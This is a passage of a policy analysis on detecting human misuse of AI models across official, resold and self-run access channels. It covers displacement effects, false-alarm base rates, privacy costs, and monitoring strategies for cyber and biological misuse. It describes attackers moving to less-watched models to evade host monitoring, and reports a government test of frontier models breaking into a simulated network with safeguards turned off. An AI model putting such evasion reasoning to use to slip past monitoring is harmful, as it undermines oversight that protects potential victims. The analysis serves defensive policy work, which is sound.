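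| Self-run models | Open-weight models that fit the hardware | The rental, if the hardware is rented | Cloud companies inspect customers' machines | Privately owned hardware |

Third-party scaffolding works with models from all five channels, so it makes more sense to look for known attack software within each channel than to treat scaffolding as a sixth.

### Where does misuse happen?

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how misuse is divided among the channels. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, said in September that most documented criminal activity had used closed models. But the companies that host closed models keep logs and publish what they find, so misuse of those models is more likely to be documented. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites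 the attacker risk model* adds that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew attention to other channels when it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC largely attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs to public attack frameworks such as ARTEX and PentAGI, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and their tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

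This is good evidence that a regime can't rely only on monitoring developers' own services. It doesn't show how many of the attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. The two groups call for different responses, because a reseller's traffic still reaches a host that could look for it. The NCSC also depends on what victims notice and report, so it may hear less about quieter attackers.

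The threat can change within weeks. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A regime that set its annual priorities that week would have based them on a calmer period than the one that followed.

Other published counts don't measure how attackers reach AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running attack frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some of these may belong to honest testers, and each framework could be using a hosted, resold or self-run model. The NCSC's annual figures cover 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity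 problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Those are routes into the victim's network, and the figures don't show whether the attacker used a model or how they reached it.

Governments could learn more by asking investigators who recover an attacker's files to record which channel the attacker used. Developers could then check how many of those attackers they had already caught. If investigators found 40 attacks that used one company's model, and the company had already banned the accounts behind 10 of them, its detection rate might be around 25%. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless attackers are easier for both investigators and the company to find.

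### Displacement

Displacement happens when misusers move from a watched channel to a less watched one. An invented example shows how much it can matter. Suppose 100 operators each run one operation. Sixty use official access, where hosts detect half of the operations. Another 25 use resold access, where hosts detect 20%, and 15 run their own models, where 2% are detected. The developers then improve their monitoring of official access until they detect 80% of the operations there.

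| Scenario | Official access | Resold access | Self-run models | Operations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 at 50% | 25 at 20% | 15 at 2% | 35.3 |
| Nobody moves | 60 at 80% | 25 at 20% | 15 at 2% | 53.3 |
| 30 move to self-run models | 30 at 80% | 25 at 20% | 45 at 2% | 29.9 |
| 30 move to resold access | 30 at 80% | 55 at 20% | 15 at 2% | 35.3 |

Better monitoring finds 18 more operations if no operators switch to self-run models. Each operator who switches reduces that gain by 0.78 operations, because their chance of detection falls from 80% to 2%. The gain disappears once about 23 of the 60 operators have switched.

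That is 38% of the people using official access, however many there are. This tipping point depends only on the detection rates, so a regime can estimate it without knowing how misuse is divided among the channels. The regime would still need to know that division to estimate how many more operations it would detect, and the detection rates are themselves uncertain.

The gain also depends on where operators move. If the 30 operators buy resold access instead, their move exactly cancels the gain. But if hosts had also raised detection of resold access from 20% to 40%, they would find 46.3 operations even after the move. Improving detection in the channel where operators are likely to go next can protect much of the gain from the first.

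How many people would switch to open models is unknown. Rescorla, who argues for concentrating on the effects of misuse, points out that attackers who switch have to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. Some will decide this isn't worth the trouble, especially if they know little about running models. But frameworks such as ARTEX work with many models, so their users may only have to change a setting to use an open model that someone else hosts.

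Counting the operations found can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose, in the same invented example, that an undetected operation does 10 units of harm with a closed model and 5 with a weaker self-run one, and that a detected operation does none. When 30 operators move to self-run models, the regime finds fewer operations, but total harm falls by 16%, from 573.5 units to 480.5, because many of the undetected operators now have a worse tool.

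Whether harm falls depends on how much worse the self-run tool is. In the example, harm falls if a self-run operation does less than about 82% of the damage of one that uses a closed model. If the two do equal damage, harm rises by 8%. Lawfare cites a test in which the open-weight Kimi 2.5 competed well with closed models on structured cyber tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who writes phishing emails would therefore lose little by moving to an open model, but someone who hunts for unknown flaws might lose a lot. Open models are only months behind, so a particular closed model won't provide this advantage for long.

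Displacement also removes a way to warn targets, a loss the harm figures don't include. Anthropic could warn the targets of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 because it could read the group's requests. Once such a group runs its own model, no host can see its requests and warn the people it is about to attack.

### Base rates and false alarms

Misusers are rare among a large service's customers, so even an excellent classifier mostly flags innocent people. In another invented example, a host has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its classifier flags 90% of the misusers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% are correct. For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 11,000.

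The same classifier would do far better in a smaller group with the same number of misusers. Among 10,000 accounts, it would wrongly flag about 10 people, and 90% of its flags would be correct. Narrowing the search first, for instance to accounts that show signs of theft or resale, can help more than improving the classifier. But the regime has to choose the group carefully, because picking everyone from a particular country would treat many students and shopkeepers as suspects because of where they live.

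Screening individual requests is harder still. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was answering over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, screening each query would produce about 2 million false alarms a day. No team of reviewers could read them all, so the host has to respond to most alarms automatically, with a mild measure such as declining a single answer.

Automatic bans would be hard to defend at these rates, because the host in the example would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 90 misusers. Human review would prevent many of these mistakes, but at 20 minutes each, one person would need about nine weeks to review the flags. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent customers and confirmed 90% of the misusers, the host would ban 81 misusers and 50 innocent people, so more than a third of its bans would still be mistakes.

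People who lose an account therefore need an appeal with a different reviewer and enough explanation to answer the accusation. A small business that depends on the service also needs a quick decision. About one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026. That rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because some innocent people never appeal and some misusers probably win.

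Review invades customers' privacy even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. Someone has to read 1,000 innocent customers' conversations to clear them, and many are very personal. Rescorla notes that people ask chatbots about their illnesses and finances, including things they might not entrust to another cloud company. Conversations that a host stores to catch criminals may also end up with people who want them for other purposes. In a lawsuit involving *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose over 20 million chat logs.

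People who know that a stranger might read their messages may also stop asking about an abusive partner or a debt. This harm would not appear in a host's statistics. A host can reduce it by deleting records quickly, limiting who may read them and promising not to use them to look for minor offences. Having software read everything and staff read only what it flags is less intrusive than letting staff browse, but the conversations must still be stored somewhere while the software reads them.

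Monitoring burdens some legitimate users more than others. Penetration testers and virologists do work that resembles misuse, so classifiers will flag them more often than accountants. Checking their credentials in advance can spare them repeated reviews, but large institutions will find it easier to prove their credentials than independent researchers will.

A regime should also add up the false alarms from all its channels. Five services that each wrongly flag 1,000 people produce 5,000 false alarms, and someone who uses several services for the same unusual job may have to explain it to each one.

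### Three strategies

A regime could concentrate on the most capable closed models, check many channels more lightly, or prioritize downstream monitoring, which looks for the harm itself.

Focusing monitoring on the best closed models makes most sense when they can do something no other model can. The UK's AISI recently tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. If very few models have an ability like this, their hosts can monitor nearly everyone who wants to use it and put their best investigators on a manageable number of services.

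The test had limits. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The strategy's main weakness is that the advantage ends once an open-weight model can do the same thing. A regime that relies on this strategy should retest open-weight models regularly and decide in advance what to do when they catch up.

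Lighter checks across many channels are the natural response to displacement. They also help when one operation uses several services, because any one of those services might notice signs of it. For example, a company that hosts open-weight models could look for the standard instructions used by known attack frameworks without reading most customers' requests.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that expanding oversight too early could spread resources thinly and produce an inefficient patchwork. They reply that governments should prepare other controls now rather than wait until controls on models have clearly failed. That is a good reason to develop and test methods for every channel, but a weaker reason to put equal effort into all of them. In the displacement example, doubling the detection rate for resold access would find five more operations, while doubling it for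 self-run models would find 0.3 more and might require cloud companies to inspect many innocent customers' machines.

Misusers can't avoid downstream monitoring by switching models. It works best when harm happens in many small steps and people can repair the early damage.

However, it puts much of the work on potential victims, and a small firm may have nobody to read its security alerts at night. Attackers may also improve faster than defenders. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that automated defences would struggle to keep up with attackers. Existing defences already let a lot of harm through. Malicious cyber activity costs organisations in Britain almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

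### Cyber intrusion and biological misuse

The six questions have quite different answers for these two kinds of misuse:

| Question | Cyber intrusion | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the models? | Open models are good enough for many attacks; the newest closed ones lead on hard targets | They can answer hard laboratory questions; how much this helps a novice is uncertain |
| How severe could it be? | Usually limited and repairable, with exceptions such as power grids | Possibly catastrophic and impossible to reverse |
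| How much is there? | A lot, and rising | Few known cases, often with unclear intent |
| What could an observer stop? | An intrusion at several stages | Planning on a hosted model, or an order for materials |
| What does it cost innocent users? | Hosts flag security testers | Hosts flag medical researchers |
| Where would misusers go next? | Another model, often easily | A self-run model, though they would still need materials |

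For cyber intrusion, most of the effort should go downstream. The NCSC says that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and this holds whichever channel the attackers used. Its recommendations include planting honeytokens, such as a fake password in a place that no legitimate user would visit. Nearly every alarm should therefore be real, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. Honeytokens also invade nobody's privacy.

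Governments can't protect every network at once. Rescorla would start with critical systems such as hospitals and power, and with widely used open-source software that no large company supports. A regime also shouldn't wait for an intrusion into these systems before acting. Boston 25 News reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter if a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid had succeeded.

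The most capable closed models deserve close monitoring, especially while they are the best at breaking into well-defended networks. Resold access should come next, because the NCSC names it as part of the recent rise and the requests still reach hosts that can act on them. Hosts of open-weight models could check for known attack frameworks. Trying to watch self-run models directly would add little, and the effort would be better spent helping likely victims.

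Biological misuse leaves much less room for error, because nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release. This justifies monitoring the most capable closed models carefully, even though misusers are probably very rare.

False alarms are a worse problem here because biological misusers are so rare. If only five of a million accounts belonged to them, about one flag in 220 from the classifier in the earlier example would be correct. A host that banned everyone it flagged would mostly stop medical research. But it could withhold a single dangerous answer until someone had checked, which might delay an honest scientist by a day. The possible harm is great enough to justify that delay. Vetting biologists in advance would spare many of them the wait.

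Rescorla argues that defences against biological and chemical weapons will largely have to be physical. He would restrict dangerous materials, watch for attempts to acquire them and screen requests to synthesise dangerous agents. Someone who switches to a self-run model to avoid a host's safeguards would still face these checks.

He also notes that many of the starting materials are easy to obtain, while the laboratory techniques can be difficult and dangerous. Physical checks on those materials may catch little, and a model's advice could be what a novice lacks. Safeguards on hosted models can withhold that advice, and monitoring can reveal who is asking for it, but only until someone publishes the weights of an equally helpful model. For biological misuse, testing a model before releasing its weights is therefore more valuable than any attempt to monitor the people who download it.
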